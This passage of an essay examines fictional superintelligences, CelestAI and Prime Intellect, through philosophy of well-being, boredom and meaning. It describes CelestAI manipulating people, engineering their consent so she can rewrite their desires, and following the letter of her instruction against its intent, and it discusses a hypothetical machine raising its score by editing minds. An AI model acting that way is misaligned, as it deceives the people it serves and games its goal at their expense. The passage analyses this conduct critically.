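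An informed Lars, sober and still human, would therefore have refused the alteration. His extrapolated volition is unknown, since some people with his appetites wish they were different and others don't. CelestAI doesn't need to know it, because her goal is to satisfy people's values, not to judge them. In *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction*, Iceman writes of machines that extrapolate their goals in ways people would dispute, but this is a different sort of extrapolation. CelestAI works out what Hanna's instruction implies, without asking what Lars would want if he were more the man he wished to be.

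### The burning building

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky argues that even a careful person could not avoid these problems by wording a wish well. He uses an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which has no mind and repeatedly resets time until a specified outcome occurs. If someone sets it for heads and tosses a coin, they will see heads, because the device has undone every toss that came up tails.

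In Yudkowsky's example, an elderly woman is inside a burning building and her child, who uses a wheelchair, can't go in to fetch her. The child has an Outcome Pump and a few seconds to program it. The child uses a photograph to identify her to the device and defines the outcome by her distance from the centre of the building, so that a reset becomes less likely the farther away she gets. The gas main then explodes and throws her body out of the wreckage, rapidly increasing her distance from the centre.

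The device has a button for users who regret their wish, and it avoids outcomes in which anyone presses it. The button doesn't help if a burning beam crushes the child before the child can reach it, because nobody presses it in that outcome either.

Adding that the mother must be alive doesn't make the wish safe, because she could be alive but in a coma, or the device could save her in a way that kills the neighbours. Each new version of the wish still leaves out something that the child cares about and had no reason to mention. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". The only safe request is for the genie to do what one *should* wish for, which works only if the genie already shares one's values.

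Prime Intellect is much better than the Outcome Pump, since it has some understanding of harm and would get the mother out unharmed. But the Three Laws are themselves a wish, and Lawrence left out the other inhabitants of the universe when he told the machine to protect human beings. Hanna's wish comes closer to Yudkowsky's safe request because it refers to whatever people value instead of listing particular goods, but it also specifies friendship and ponies.

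CelestAI is probably clever enough to know what Hanna really meant. TV Tropes describes CelestAI as understanding human morality and even claiming that her actions would pass as ethical by human standards, though she doesn't specify whose. But knowing what Hanna meant gives CelestAI no reason to do it, since her goal is what Hanna wrote.

### Three theories of what makes a life go well

Even a machine that understood people perfectly would need to know what benefits them. Many readers of these stories assume some form of the desire theory of well-being, on which a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. Its two main rivals are hedonism, on which only pleasure and the absence of pain make a life good for the person living it, and objective-list theory, on which some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. The philosopher Derek Parfit,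 who set out this three-way division in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), suggested that the good things might include knowledge, the development of one's abilities and being a good parent, and that the bad things might include being deceived and being manipulated.

A consistent hedonist has to say that the wireheads, AnneMarie included, are the best-off people in Cyberspace. Equestria also does well, since its residents suffer no more than minor physical pain, although some mental suffering remains. But a hedonist should find it wasteful, because CelestAI uses computing power for friendship that she could use for pleasure alone. Readers who find these conclusions absurd already doubt hedonism, as do those who would refuse Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives people any experience they like while they float in a tank.

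On the desire theory, Cyberspace is good for people whose desires a machine can meet on request, which may be nearly everyone, and bad for Caroline. Equestria seems to fit the theory well too, but "satisfied" has two meanings. A desire is satisfied when the desired thing happens, while a person feels satisfied when they believe it has happened. Suppose Light Sparks wants nobody to come to harm for his sake. When CelestAI takes apart an inhabited planet, she frustrates that desire, and on a strict desire theory his life goes worse even though he never finds out and feels wonderful.

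An objective-list theorist will find both good and bad in each world. Cyberspace offers endless time for knowledge and achievement, though nothing obliges anyone to use it that way. In Equestria, Light Sparks studies magic and everyone has friends, but CelestAI manipulates people on a huge scale, which is bad for them however they feel about it. The theory can explain why Lars seems to be wasting eternity. The drawback is that it implies he would be better off with things he doesn't want. Parfit was tempted by a combined view, on which the best thing for a person is to be doing something worthwhile and to want to be doing it.

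### Which desires count

Parfit raised two objections to simple versions of the desire theory, and both bear on what the machines do.

In the first, Parfit meets a stranger who is thought to have a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They part, and he forgets the meeting. Much later, without his knowing, the stranger is cured. If every fulfilled desire makes a person's life go better, the cure has benefited him, which is hard to believe.

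The usual response is to count only desires about one's own life. Parfit shows that events a person never learns about can still matter under this restriction. He imagines a parent in exile who will never learn how the children turned out. If their lives go badly, partly because of mistakes the parent made in raising them, the parent has failed at something central to the parent's own life. A father who uploads and leaves his children on Earth is in much the same position. Light Sparks's wish that nobody be harmed for his sake is partly about strangers and partly about his own life.

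In his second objection, Parfit imagines offering to make someone addicted to a drug that gives no pleasure and does no damage. Each morning the addict wakes with an extremely strong desire for an injection. The desire would become painful if it went unmet for an hour, but the drug is always at hand. Over forty years that makes about 14,600 strong desires, all promptly fulfilled. Almost nobody would want this offer, though it would be a very good one if well-being were simply the sum of fulfilled desires.

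Parfit suggests that a desire theorist should count only global desires, which are desires about one's life as a whole or a large part of it. On this view, someone who would prefer, on the whole, not to live as an addict gains nothing from daily drug injections that satisfy the craving.

CelestAI's reward system raises a similar worry. She awards points, called bits, and gives badges for almost everything. According to TV Tropes, these are useful only for bragging rights and for steering people who like to watch a number go up. Light Sparks compares his awards and wonders whether an epiphany has really made him four times happier than a particularly good round of sex. The bits do no harm if they measure satisfaction he would have had anyway, but they resemble Parfit's injections if CelestAI has encouraged a craving for them so that she can satisfy it.

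Circumstances shape desires too. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discusses people who, like the fox in the fable, stop wanting what they can't get. He calls their changed desires adaptive preferences. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that people who have been deprived for a long time often learn to want very little, so counting their fulfilled desires makes their lives look better than they are.

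This weakens the evidence from contented residents. People who agree to upload late do so as civilisation collapses and the life they would have preferred disappears. Someone born in Cyberspace has never needed to do anything, so they may not miss that need. But the argument can also count against Caroline. She lived to 106 in a world of work and illness, and her longing for struggle may be her own adaptation to it. Elster also describes people who want things because they are out of reach, which is roughly Samuel's diagnosis of her.

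### Wanting, liking and approving

Wanting something, enjoying it and thinking it worth having usually go together, but they don't have to. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, neuroscientists at the University of Michigan, studied rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in their brains and would starve next to food. Yet the rats made the same facial movements of enjoyment as healthy rats when the researchers put sugar in their mouths. They still liked sugar but no longer wanted it. Many addicts, by contrast, crave a drug they no longer enjoy.

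People can also want something without approving of wanting it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict who wants his drug and also wants not to want it. People take sides in their inner conflicts through desires like the second one, which are about their own desires.

A machine that tracked only what people want would keep supplying drugs to an unwilling addict. If it tracked only what they like, it would make everyone a wirehead, whose pleasure comes from direct stimulation of the brain. If it tracked only what they approve of, it would give them the lives they praise, but someone who admires early rising and difficult novels might dread living that way for centuries.

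Prime Intellect can't tell whether a request reflects a wish, a desire or a value. For example, a death jockey who begs for rescue halfway through a Death Contract has stated two conflicting wishes. Prime Intellect holds her to the earlier one, but it can't check which she would stand by the next day.

The wireheads in Williams's novel may enjoy themselves less than they seem to. In the 1950s, experimenters found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to stimulate certain parts of their own brains, and many people took this as proof of intense pleasure. Berridge has argued that such stimulation may produce craving with little enjoyment. Lawrence and Caroline assume that the wireheads enjoy themselves, and in a novel that may be enough to make it true. But a machine forbidden to examine minds could not distinguish pleasure from endless craving.

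CelestAI can see all three. During his first month, Lars gets the drink and sex he wants but doesn't like his life. She could look for a life he would like better, but she changes what he likes instead.

### Satisfying a desire by changing it

Lars is an extreme case of something that happens to everyone who uploads. According to TV Tropes, CelestAI adjusts uploaded people's minds so that they find ponies physically attractive. She then supplies attractive ponies. Lawrence's two late prohibitions stop Prime Intellect from adjusting minds this way on its own initiative, but they also make it bad at judging what people want.

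A machine told to maximise satisfaction can easily succeed by changing people's desires. Suppose a resident has ten equally strong desires, six of which are fulfilled. CelestAI could fulfil the other four, which might be difficult. If her goal is to maximise the proportion of desires fulfilled, she could instead delete those four and raise the figure from 60 to 100 per cent. If her goal is to maximise the total, she could add a thousand new desires that are trivial to meet, as in Parfit's drug example. Either way her score goes up, but it is hard to see what good she has done the resident.

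According to TV Tropes, she may alter a person's mind only if the person wants the change at a fundamental level and agrees aloud or in writing. But the consent need not be informed, and she is free to arrange the events that lead up to it, so in practice she can produce the desire that the safeguard requires.

A desire theorist can reply that only the desires people had before the change should count. If Lars never wanted to become a contented pony, his later contentment doesn't show that CelestAI benefited him. This reply fits the feeling that she has cheated.

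But Lars did want the alteration before CelestAI made it, and he asked for it. To exclude his request, the theorist has to use his wishes from before she began to influence him, perhaps before his miserable month or before the beer. She has been studying her players since the game began, so for some of them the cut-off might have to be years earlier. The earlier it is, the less those wishes have to do with the person whose life is being judged. After a million years in Equestria, a resident's life would still be measured against the wishes they had in 2012.

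The rule also excludes changes that most people welcome. A child who hates piano practice may become an adult who loves to play, and that love should surely count. Someone who asks a doctor to remove a craving for cigarettes is better off without it, even though the treatment works by altering a desire.

A more careful theorist would count new desires only if they came from learning or free reflection rather than trickery. Lars's request would then fail because CelestAI engineered it, while the pianist's love of music would pass. The theorist can't rely on asking Lars whether he minds how he got his new desires, since CelestAI can make him not mind. So the theorist needs a standard for acceptable influence that doesn't depend on what Lars now wants, and has to explain why manipulation spoils a desire when education doesn't. The obvious explanation is that being manipulated is bad for people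 whether or not they object, but that explanation uses an item from the objective list.

Some desire theorists would rather accept the result. They can say that the altered Lars is well off, and that CelestAI wronged him by manipulating his consent but didn't make his life worse. This keeps the theory simple and still lets them condemn her. But it means they can't say that Lars's new life is bad for him, and they would have to say the same about anyone a machine had altered to be delighted with an empty room.

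## Whether endless satisfaction becomes boring

Many people suspect that even a machine that knew exactly what each person wanted would eventually fail to satisfy them, because anything becomes dull if it lasts long enough. The philosopher Bernard Williams (not the novelist Roger Williams) gave the best-known argument for this in "The Makropulos Case" (1973). He thought that an endless life would become unbearable for any human being, even one who never aged.

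### The Makropulos argument

The essay takes its title from a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. Its heroine, Elina Makropulos, drank an elixir of life and has been 42 for three hundred years. Everything now leaves her bored and cold. She refuses another dose and dies, and a young woman destroys the recipe while several older men protest.

Bernard Williams thinks an endless life is worth wanting only if it meets two conditions. The person who lives it must really be me, not just somebody similar, and the life must appeal to me given the aims I have now.

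Whether an endless life appeals to someone depends on what Bernard Williams calls categorical desires. A conditional desire, such as the desire for food or oxygen, presupposes that a person will go on living. A categorical desire, such as the desire to see their children grow up, finish a novel or win a political fight, gives them a reason to stay alive.

Felipe Pereira and Travis Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, break the argument into steps, which run roughly as follows:

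1. Every categorical desire runs out in time, because the person either satisfies it or loses interest.
2. So in an endless life there comes a day when none of the person's present categorical desires is left.
3. After that day, the person is either intolerably bored or lives for new and different desires.
4. A person who is that bored has no reason to go on.
5. A life built on entirely new desires has too little to do with who the person is now for them to want it.
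6. So nobody has a reason now to want to live past that day.

On this account, Elina became bored because she had a definite character, and in three centuries everything that could matter to a woman of that character had happened to her. She was not unusually prone to boredom, and other people would eventually become bored too, though it might take them longer.

### Whether every desire runs out

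John Martin Fischer, in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994), objects that Bernard Williams pictures endless life as a single activity that has to stay absorbing forever. But people ordinarily mix friendship, family, work, art and exercise, any of which might become tedious if they did nothing else. Fischer also objects to a double standard. We consider a mortal life worth living even if it contains long stretches of boredom or pain, so an immortal life shouldn't have to be fascinating at every moment.

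Fischer's main point is that people stop wanting some pleasures once they have had them, but keep wanting others. Someone who is afraid of heights might climb Mount Whitney to prove that they can, feel deeply satisfied and never want to climb anything again. Fischer calls such pleasures self-exhausting. Food, sex and music are repeatable pleasures, because the appetite for them returns even after they have satisfied a person completely.

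A colleague told Fischer about André, who loved goose liver. André once found it superbly cooked in a small Swiss town and stayed three extra days to order it every evening. Even André would tire of it if he ate it at every meal, but Fischer sees no reason why well-spaced pleasures should ever become boring. He feels the same about listening to Bach's second partita for solo violin.

This reply depends on the appetite coming back completely. Suppose André eats goose liver once every ten years for a million years, which makes 100,000 dinners, and each dinner gives him 99.99 per cent as much pleasure as the one before. He would never notice the decline in a normal lifetime, but he would enjoy the last dinner less than one twenty-thousandth as much as the first. If his appetite recovered fully each time, he would enjoy them equally. We don't know which is true of people, because nobody has lived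 long enough to find out.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan expects satisfaction to decline. After seeing billions of works of art, he says, a person would still come across pictures they hadn't seen, but these would no longer be new in a way that engaged them. Pereira and Timmerman reply that no obvious principle determines how fast the value of further experiences should fall. It seems especially odd to say that after a certain number of close friendships, another one would add nothing to a person's life.

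Some projects may also be impossible to finish. Fischer and Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin, in *Immortality and Boredom* (2014), give the example of wanting to read every novel, which is impossible because writers will always produce more. Others have suggested the pursuit of truth or justice. The podcast Mortality Matters accepts that some projects have no end but says that Fischer overestimates how many, since people with unlimited time would complete far more than we can. With a godlike machine, even fewer endless projects would remain. It could end most injustice within hours, and in Roger Williams's novel the scientists run out of questions within a month.

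Desires about other people may last longer. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin distinguish self-focused desires, which are for one's own experiences or condition, from other-focused ones, such as wanting one's child to enjoy an ice cream. A grandmother who is sick of ice cream can still want to see the next grandchild taste it. Since the people of Cyberspace keep having children, they needn't run out of people to care about.

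Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa's *Immortality without boredom* (2009) distinguishes situational boredom from habitual boredom. Situational boredom is a response to something in particular, such as a long speech, and normally ends when that thing does. Habitual boredom is a lasting condition in which hardly anything interests a person. Repetition obviously causes situational boredom, but Bernard Williams's argument requires it to cause something much more like habitual boredom. That is less obvious, because some people are habitually bored at twenty, while others happily do the same job for forty years. Bortolotti and Nagasawa conclude that Williams has not shown that an immortal must become bored.

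A defender could answer that Elina's trouble is having nothing left that she wants to live for, rather than a mood, and that this might be true even of someone who still enjoyed meals. The argument would then not depend on the psychology of boredom. But it would rest entirely on the claim that every categorical desire runs out, for which Bernard Williams offers little support beyond Elina's example.

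### Forgetting

People might also avoid boredom by forgetting. Christopher Belshaw, whose reply Pereira and Timmerman discuss, says that if his twentieth *Hamlet* bores him, it is partly because he remembers the other nineteen in some detail. An immortal with an ordinary human memory would keep forgetting old experiences and could enjoy them again.

Eric Schwitzgebel's *Goldfish Pool Immortality* (2014) includes a passage of fiction about ornamental carp that supposedly remember only the last thirty seconds, so they are always surprised by the pool and by companions they have known for a century. If readers protest that this isn't what they meant by living for ever, Schwitzgebel asks whether they are sure.

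Another philosopher, Roy Perrett, finds the prospect "nauseating". A person who keeps forgetting their progress towards a goal will either never reach it or have reached it countless times already, and he thinks neither gives their life any value. But the harm depends largely on how much they forget. Someone who rereads a detective story after twenty years is no worse off for having forgotten who did it. André, however, remembers his best dinners as fondly as other people remember old friends. If a machine wiped those memories so that he never tired of goose liver, it would take away part of what he loves about it.

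### Whether a changed person's future is worth wanting

An immortal might avoid boredom by acquiring new desires. Bernard Williams doubts that this helps, because the immortal might change so much that they would have no reason now to look forward to that later life. A thought experiment by Jeff McMahan supports him. A twenty-year-old will die of an illness within five years unless she takes a cure that gives her about sixty more, all of them happy. But the cure changes her personality. She will hate the sports she loves now, lose touch with her friends and work on projects that would seem bizarre to her today. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate to take the cure or to refuse it.

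The cure changes her all at once, however, while life usually changes people slowly. Sophie-Grace Chappell compares a person's projects to the overlapping threads in a rope, which continues even though no thread runs its whole length. But Marya Schechtman had argued some years earlier that people can also lose their identity slowly. Someone who despises fanatics would not be comforted to learn that they would become one gradually.

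David Benatar thinks the argument proves too much. Young children lack almost all the desires they will have as adults, and some would be appalled to hear what they will do for a living. A co-author of the 2020 paper wanted to be a professional footballer and became a philosopher, but it would be absurd to say that he had no reason as a child to want to grow up.

Fischer says that whether the objection holds depends on how the change comes about. Someone who loves the noise of Manhattan can look forward to a quiet retirement somewhere warm, because they expect to come to prefer it through experience and reflection. They would feel differently about a preference produced by brainwashing or deceit. This seems right, and it answers the objection for many immortal lives, but not obviously for those of CelestAI's residents, who agree to changes that she has steered them towards.

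### Betting on an endless life

Fischer might be right about some people and wrong about others. A. G. Gorman's *Williams and the Desirability of Body‐Bound Immortality Revisited* (2017) allows that people with special psychological features might enjoy living for ever, but argues that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. Such a person would need at least one desire that never loses its interest, and the ability to return to a forgotten project without finding it futile. Gorman thinks people could only find out whether they have these features by living far longer than anyone has. Gorman's *Holism, Particularity, and the Vividness of Life* (2022) urges similar caution about Fischer's idea that experiences could fascinate us endlessly.

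Pereira and Timmerman answer that refusing immortality is a gamble too, since a person who refuses may miss an infinite amount of good. Accepting it also looks like a much better bet if one can later choose to die. Elina could stop taking the elixir, and she lived three extra centuries before she did. Her case is therefore hardly an argument against taking the elixir, though it is one against being unable to die.

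Philosophers have not settled whether endless satisfaction becomes boring. In Stephen Cave and Fischer's *Should You Choose to Live Forever*, a recent book-length debate, Cave says that anyone who hopes for immortality faces dilemmas including boredom and meaninglessness, or overpopulation and social injustice. Fischer defends much longer lives that would still be recognisably human. Boredom might be a problem even with a machine like Prime Intellect, though overpopulation would not be a serious one, because the machine can make as many planets as people need.

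### How learning uses up fun

In *Complex Novelty* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that people get bored with an activity when they have learned its pattern. His example is the Rubik's Cube. Someone who has never seen one learns a lot from solving it, including the idea of an operator, a series of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest almost undisturbed. The second cube is less exciting, and even a bigger one teaches little that is as important. An insight is valuable because it makes many later problems easier, but this also makes them less fun.

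A quick learner uses things up sooner, but intelligence also makes some kinds of fun possible, since a chimpanzee can't enjoy the cube at all. Yudkowsky thinks a problem is fun when it lies between trivial and impossible. As a mind learns and grows, some problems become too easy and others come within reach. For example, solving the cube makes it easier to invent group theory, the mathematics of symmetry.

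The supply of enjoyable problems might grow slowly and still be ample. If it rose only with the square of a mind's size, a mind ten times larger would have a hundred times as many. Yudkowsky expects people would outgrow each stage long before finishing it, and he finds this a little sad.

Yudkowsky can't prove that there will always be something new to learn, but he considers the Busy Beaver problem suggestive evidence. The problem is to find the longest that a Turing machine, a very simple imaginary computer, can run before stopping if it has a given number of internal states. The answers for one, two, three and four states are 1, 6, 21 and 107 steps. The answer for five, 47,176,870, was still a conjecture when he wrote, and an online collaboration proved it in 2024. No single program can give the answer for every number of states, so mathematicians will never have a method that solves every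 case. Yudkowsky concedes that a person might not want to spend eternity studying slightly larger Turing machines.

One reader argued that once people can copy an insight straight into their brains, learning it the slow way means pretending that the quick way doesn't exist. The reader thought there might not be enough real problems for everyone, and that inventing pointless ones would be busywork. This problem applies directly to a world with Prime Intellect.

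Growth also brings back the worry about change, because a mind that keeps getting cleverer may eventually have little in common with the person it started as. Fischer would probably accept this change, since it comes from learning and the person at each stage can see why the next is worth reaching.

### A machine that explores and then repeats

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) argues that a sufficiently clever being could manage perfectly well without boredom to prompt it to look for something better, but that its life would lack something humans value.

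He points out that human boredom is selective. People don't want to tire of breathing or thinking, although both go on all the time, but they do want to tire of replaying one level of a video game, even if the colour of the pixels changes slightly. He suggests that they want a steady trickle of things they can still learn from.

Any creature has to divide its time between using the best option it knows and looking for a better one. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, a cognitive science paper, proposes that boredom is a signal that helps people manage this trade-off. The paper also suggests that seeking information has come to have value apart from any immediate reward. A perfectly efficient machine needs to explore only while it expects to find something better, so it doesn't need to value seeking information for its own sake.

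Suppose a machine plans the life of someone who will live for a million days, or about 2,700 years. There are ten possible activities. The machine tries each for 100 days, which takes 1,000 days in all and is enough to show which one is best. The person then spends the remaining 999,000 days, or 99.9 per cent of their life, doing that one thing. In a longer life, the share spent exploring would be even smaller. Over a billion days, it would be one day in a million.

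Suppose the best activity is worth 10 points a day and each of the others 5. The machine's plan earns 5,500 points during the trials and 9,990,000 afterwards. Someone who divided the million days equally among the ten activities would earn 5.5 million. If only points count, this person has lost about 45 per cent of the available value.

If the person gets tired of the best activity, it earns fewer points, so the machine has a reason to vary the days. But the machine could also remove the person's capacity to get tired of it. If that takes few resources, it scores higher than any amount of variety.

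Yudkowsky concludes that people value novelty for its own sake. Evolution may have given them boredom to make them explore, but they now care about new things whether or not exploring is useful, much as they enjoy sex when using birth control. A machine won't come to care about novelty just by becoming more efficient. Either its makers have to include novelty in its goal, or it has to learn that the people it serves value novelty.

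Some readers thought Yudkowsky was describing his own tastes. Plenty of people enjoy bowling, or play the same racing game thousands of times, and don't seem to be looking for insights. Others replied that these players notice new details, or enjoy the company of friends, who are a little different each time. That is probably true, but if watching the same film again counts as novelty, so does almost any activity. People seem to differ in how much novelty they need, and a contented bowler would not benefit from a machine that forced him to have as much as Yudkowsky wants.

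### Peer and the table legs

*Complex Novelty* opens with a passage Yudkowsky finds "utterly horrifying", from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994). Peer is an uploaded man whose exoself, a program outside his mind, gives him a new passion at random intervals. His current passion is woodwork. He has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. At ten legs a day, this would have taken him more than 44 years. Before taking up woodwork, he contributed to group theory, wrote over three hundred comic operas and spent 67 years studying the brain.

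Peer has cured boredom by editing his mind, and it is hard to say what has gone wrong. He enjoys his work, and he has a categorical desire, since he wants to go on living at least until he has made 200,000 table legs. When he loses interest in table legs, another passion will replace it. Fischer could object that these changes don't come from reflecting on experience, but Peer might answer that he likes living this way and that most people don't choose their passions either.

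Yudkowsky objects that Peer learns nothing from carving his latest table leg that he didn't know from the others, and that if he is going to rewrite himself to enjoy that, he might as well rewrite himself to enjoy noughts and crosses. Yudkowsky's earlier page *Singularity Fun Theory* describes a thousand years of happy table-leg carving as a prospect that worries people who look forward to such technology. It suggests that complex new problems, which break down into smaller and smaller ones, would be a kind of fun that never runs out.

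He also takes the passage to mean that Peer has run out of anything better to do. A reader pointed out that the exoself seems to choose Peer's passions at random, so table legs may have followed mathematics by chance. This reading is more natural, since the passage describes the changes as random. It makes Peer's life look less desperate, because his next passion could be astronomy, but it also means Peer doesn't care whether it is astronomy or more table legs.

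Another reader asked whether Yudkowsky wouldn't carve even four legs to make a table, and defended the pleasure of doing things that teach nothing. A third found proving useless theorems forever a more horrifying prospect than endless physical pleasure.

Peer doesn't dislike his life, so readers who are disturbed by it must care about learning and novelty for some reason other than his happiness, as Yudkowsky's account of boredom predicts. Readers who aren't disturbed see boredom as just an unpleasant feeling, like toothache, and should be glad that Peer has found a way to stop feeling it.

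### Boredom in Cyberspace and in Equestria

Prime Intellect does nothing about boredom unless somebody asks. It isn't allowed to interpret people's minds, so it can't predict boredom, and a bored person has to think of their own remedy. New planets and new bodies are easy to request, and if Fischer is right about repeatable pleasures, they might keep someone happy indefinitely. Forgetting is harder to arrange, because the machine would have to interpret a mind to find the right memory.

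People in Cyberspace also have no reason to hurry. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin mostly defend what they call medical immortality, in which people don't die of age or disease but could still die by falling off a cliff. They therefore can't count on having another chance to do what they want. In Cyberspace, the machine restores people after such accidents, so they can always do it later.

The wireheads have found a remedy for boredom that works. Like the machine in the million-day example, they have found the option with the highest score and settled on it. Caroline argues that everyone must eventually join them. If the chance of starting were 1 in 1,000 each year, about 55 per cent of people would still have avoided it after six hundred years, and fewer than 1 per cent after five thousand. Her argument assumes that the chance doesn't fall much over time. If that chance halved every century,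 about 82 per cent would never start. People who have resisted for six centuries may not be tempted. But boredom makes people try new things, which in Cyberspace include wireheading.

CelestAI has to prevent boredom in anyone who values novelty, because boredom would leave that value unsatisfied. She is very well placed to do this. She could space André's dinners perfectly, though the goose liver would have to grow on a plant. She makes Light Sparks learn magic from the beginning, which gives him problems that are neither trivial nor impossible.

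But CelestAI can also ask residents to let her change them, as she did with Lars. If someone tires of Equestria, she can invent something new or get their consent to make them enjoy what is already there. Hanna's instruction gives her no reason to prefer inventing something unless the resident values their own restlessness, and even then she is good at persuading people. A resident could therefore end up much like Peer, having agreed to every change.

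Becoming unbearably bored would also be worse in Cyberspace than in CelestAI's world. CelestAI occasionally lets a resident die, so one who becomes as bored as Elina has some hope of dying as she did. Prime Intellect never allows a permanent death, so anyone who becomes unbearably bored in Cyberspace has to stay bored, become a wirehead or bring down the world.

### Whether Caroline is bored

Caroline looks like a clear example of the Makropulos problem. She is about seven hundred years old, twice Elina's age, and has kept much the same character throughout. She complains that in Cyberspace there is only time to pass. Her career as a death jockey looks like a search for novelty, since she keeps inventing more elaborate ways to die.

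Boredom doesn't fit the timing of Caroline's trouble. Elina needed three hundred years to use up her interests, but Caroline's trouble began as soon as the machine took over, when she had just recovered her youth and had hardly tried anything. She says that she has not considered herself human since the Change.

Unlike Elina, who is cold towards everything, Caroline hates Prime Intellect, takes an elaborate revenge on AnneMarie and crosses an ocean to confront Lawrence. She has desires that give her reasons to go on living, even if the strongest is to end the world she lives in. Repetition doesn't bother her either. Rowing her canoe is about as repetitive as carving table legs, but it absorbs her completely.

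Habitual boredom might fit her better, since it can begin without repetition, but she should then have been bored in the canoe too. A loss of purpose explains her complaint better. Even if Prime Intellect gave her a new planet every morning, she would still object that nothing depended on what she did there.

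## Whether life can have meaning when nothing is needed

Just before Cyberspace collapses, Caroline tells Prime Intellect that human beings need something to fight or work for. Seventy-three years later, dying on the empty Earth, she tells her eldest daughter, Nugget, that in the machine's world "Nothing mattered", neither pain nor accomplishments. She gives tattoos as an example. In Cyberspace, anyone could get new ones without pain, move them around or wish them away. The tattoos she has now matter to her because she will die with them.

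Put together, her remarks make an argument:

1. A life has meaning only if something is at stake in it.
2. Something is at stake only if the person could lose it for good, or could fail to get it.
3. Prime Intellect restores whatever people lose and supplies whatever they lack.
4. So in Cyberspace nothing is at stake.
5. So life in Cyberspace has no meaning.

The conclusion follows from the first three steps, none of which depends on boredom, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of those steps.

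Caroline also objects that nothing Prime Intellect provided would be uniquely hers, so she goes naked and leaves her hair tangled. She types on a keyboard, practises skills she calls useless, and builds her muscles with exercise. Her complaint is about achievement, and she could have the same complaint in a dangerous world if somebody else always did the work.

### What the Death Contract gives back

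Death jockeying is Caroline's attempt to restore the stakes. Early in Williams's novel, she accepts a challenge from Timothy, a 22-year-old who has spent two years designing an ordeal and has been through it 23 times. She agrees to a standard Death Contract for twelve hours. Prime Intellect stops listening to her, and she jumps into Timothy's pit and breaks her leg. She soon finds his traps silly, so she uses one to kill herself and get out.

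Timothy is offended and tells her it's just a game. "That is exactly the problem," she says. Before the Change, she spent years dying in a nursing home without knowing that anything would come afterwards, and to her, not knowing is part of death.

The contract restores pain, effort and fear of what will happen in the next minute. Unlike most games, it also doesn't let the player quit easily. But it can't restore the possibility of loss. When Caroline jumps, she knows that whatever happens in the pit, she will get to her party on time that evening.

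Caroline risked more than this only once, when she had herself infected with rabies. The disease damaged her brain so badly that Prime Intellect needed 56 hours to reconstruct her, partly from temporary records it had already marked for erasure. It told her there had been a small chance of failure and that it would never allow such an experiment again. Caroline is proud of the episode, as one would expect from her argument.

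But she is prouder of being the highest-ranked death jockey, which she considers a real accomplishment. She has to keep working at it because new contenders are always arriving. Although nobody in this competition can die for good, she could lose her rank, and Prime Intellect can't give everyone first place. So the thing she values most about her life in Cyberspace is at stake, which already casts doubt on step 3.

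### Loss without death

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler offers the best support for Caroline's link between value and mortality. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he argues that people who could not die would lack much of what makes valuing possible, whether or not they were bored. Human lives have stages, and we judge success partly by the stage a person has reached. Many of the things we value, such as health, safety and courage, make sense only where illness and danger are possible. We also have to decide what matters more because we don't have time for everything, and someone who eventually would have that time would never have to give anything up.

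Scheffler claims that people could not care about anything in the way they do if they never died. He is not saying that death is pleasant or that it is unreasonable to fear it.

He is probably right that immortals would value some things differently. Being careful about one's health would make little sense in Cyberspace, and courage would be rare outside a Death Contract. But that does not show that nothing would matter, because people can lose things permanently without dying.

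Timothy's parents are devout Catholics who live with like-minded people in a world they designed together. He signed for independence at fourteen, so they had fourteen years to bring him up. If they had spent those years elsewhere, they could not have made up for it later, even with eternal life.

Other people are also outside the machine's control. It will do almost anything a person asks, but if the request affects somebody else, that person has to agree. So a person can't use it to make a former friend forgive them or a stranger fall in love with them. People in Cyberspace can still break promises or say cruel things that others never forget.

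Caroline should know that actions in Cyberspace can still matter. Her revenge destroyed AnneMarie's mind, and six centuries of nearly unlimited power have not repaired it. Caroline herself uses AnneMarie's fate as a reason to end the world, which it could not be if nothing in Cyberspace mattered.

A defender of Scheffler could reply that these losses are smaller than the ones mortals face. Someone who loses a friend in Cyberspace has forever to make another, and parents there never have to fear for a child's life. For mortal parents, that fear is a large part of love. But they also love grown children who are safe and well, and no one thinks this love is empty because the children don't need protection.

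High stakes don't guarantee that life will seem to matter, either. In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Williams describes card counters he knew from casinos who were winning or losing tens of thousands of dollars an hour and could barely hide their boredom. They tracked the cards so well that they knew they would come out ahead over time, despite individual losses. Williams says that winning the first million was an adventure, but the second was a grind. He concludes that happiness is a state while life is a process, and that people enjoy completing a task because it changes them.

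Scheffler's book contains another argument that fits the story better. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after their death. He expects many people would lose interest in much of what they now do, such as looking for a cure for cancer, even though the disaster would not shorten their own lives. He concludes that people care more than they realise about the human beings who will come after them.

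This suggests that a good deal of meaning comes from contributing to something that will continue. In Cyberspace, humanity will continue as long as the machine does, but it hardly needs anyone's contribution. This view gives no support to crashing the machine with everyone inside.

### Obstacles people choose

People can still set themselves unnecessary obstacles even if Prime Intellect has removed the necessary ones. Timothy and Lawrence have both done this, Lawrence with the Task that keeps visitors away from him.

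The philosopher Bernard Suits thought such activities might be the best thing people could do. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole and could carry it there, but she accepts a rule that she must hit it with a club, because without such a rule there would be no golf.

Suits then imagines a Utopia in which machines supply every good and nobody has to work. One resident gets restless and asks to build a house, though he could have one at once. Another wants to do science, though all the answers are already recorded. Suits's hero, the Grasshopper of the fable, points out that both are playing games. The builder has chosen a slower way to get a house, and the scientist is working out answers that could be looked up, as people do with crosswords. The Grasshopper concludes that the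 ideal life would consist of playing games, since in Utopia there is no other reason to do anything difficult.

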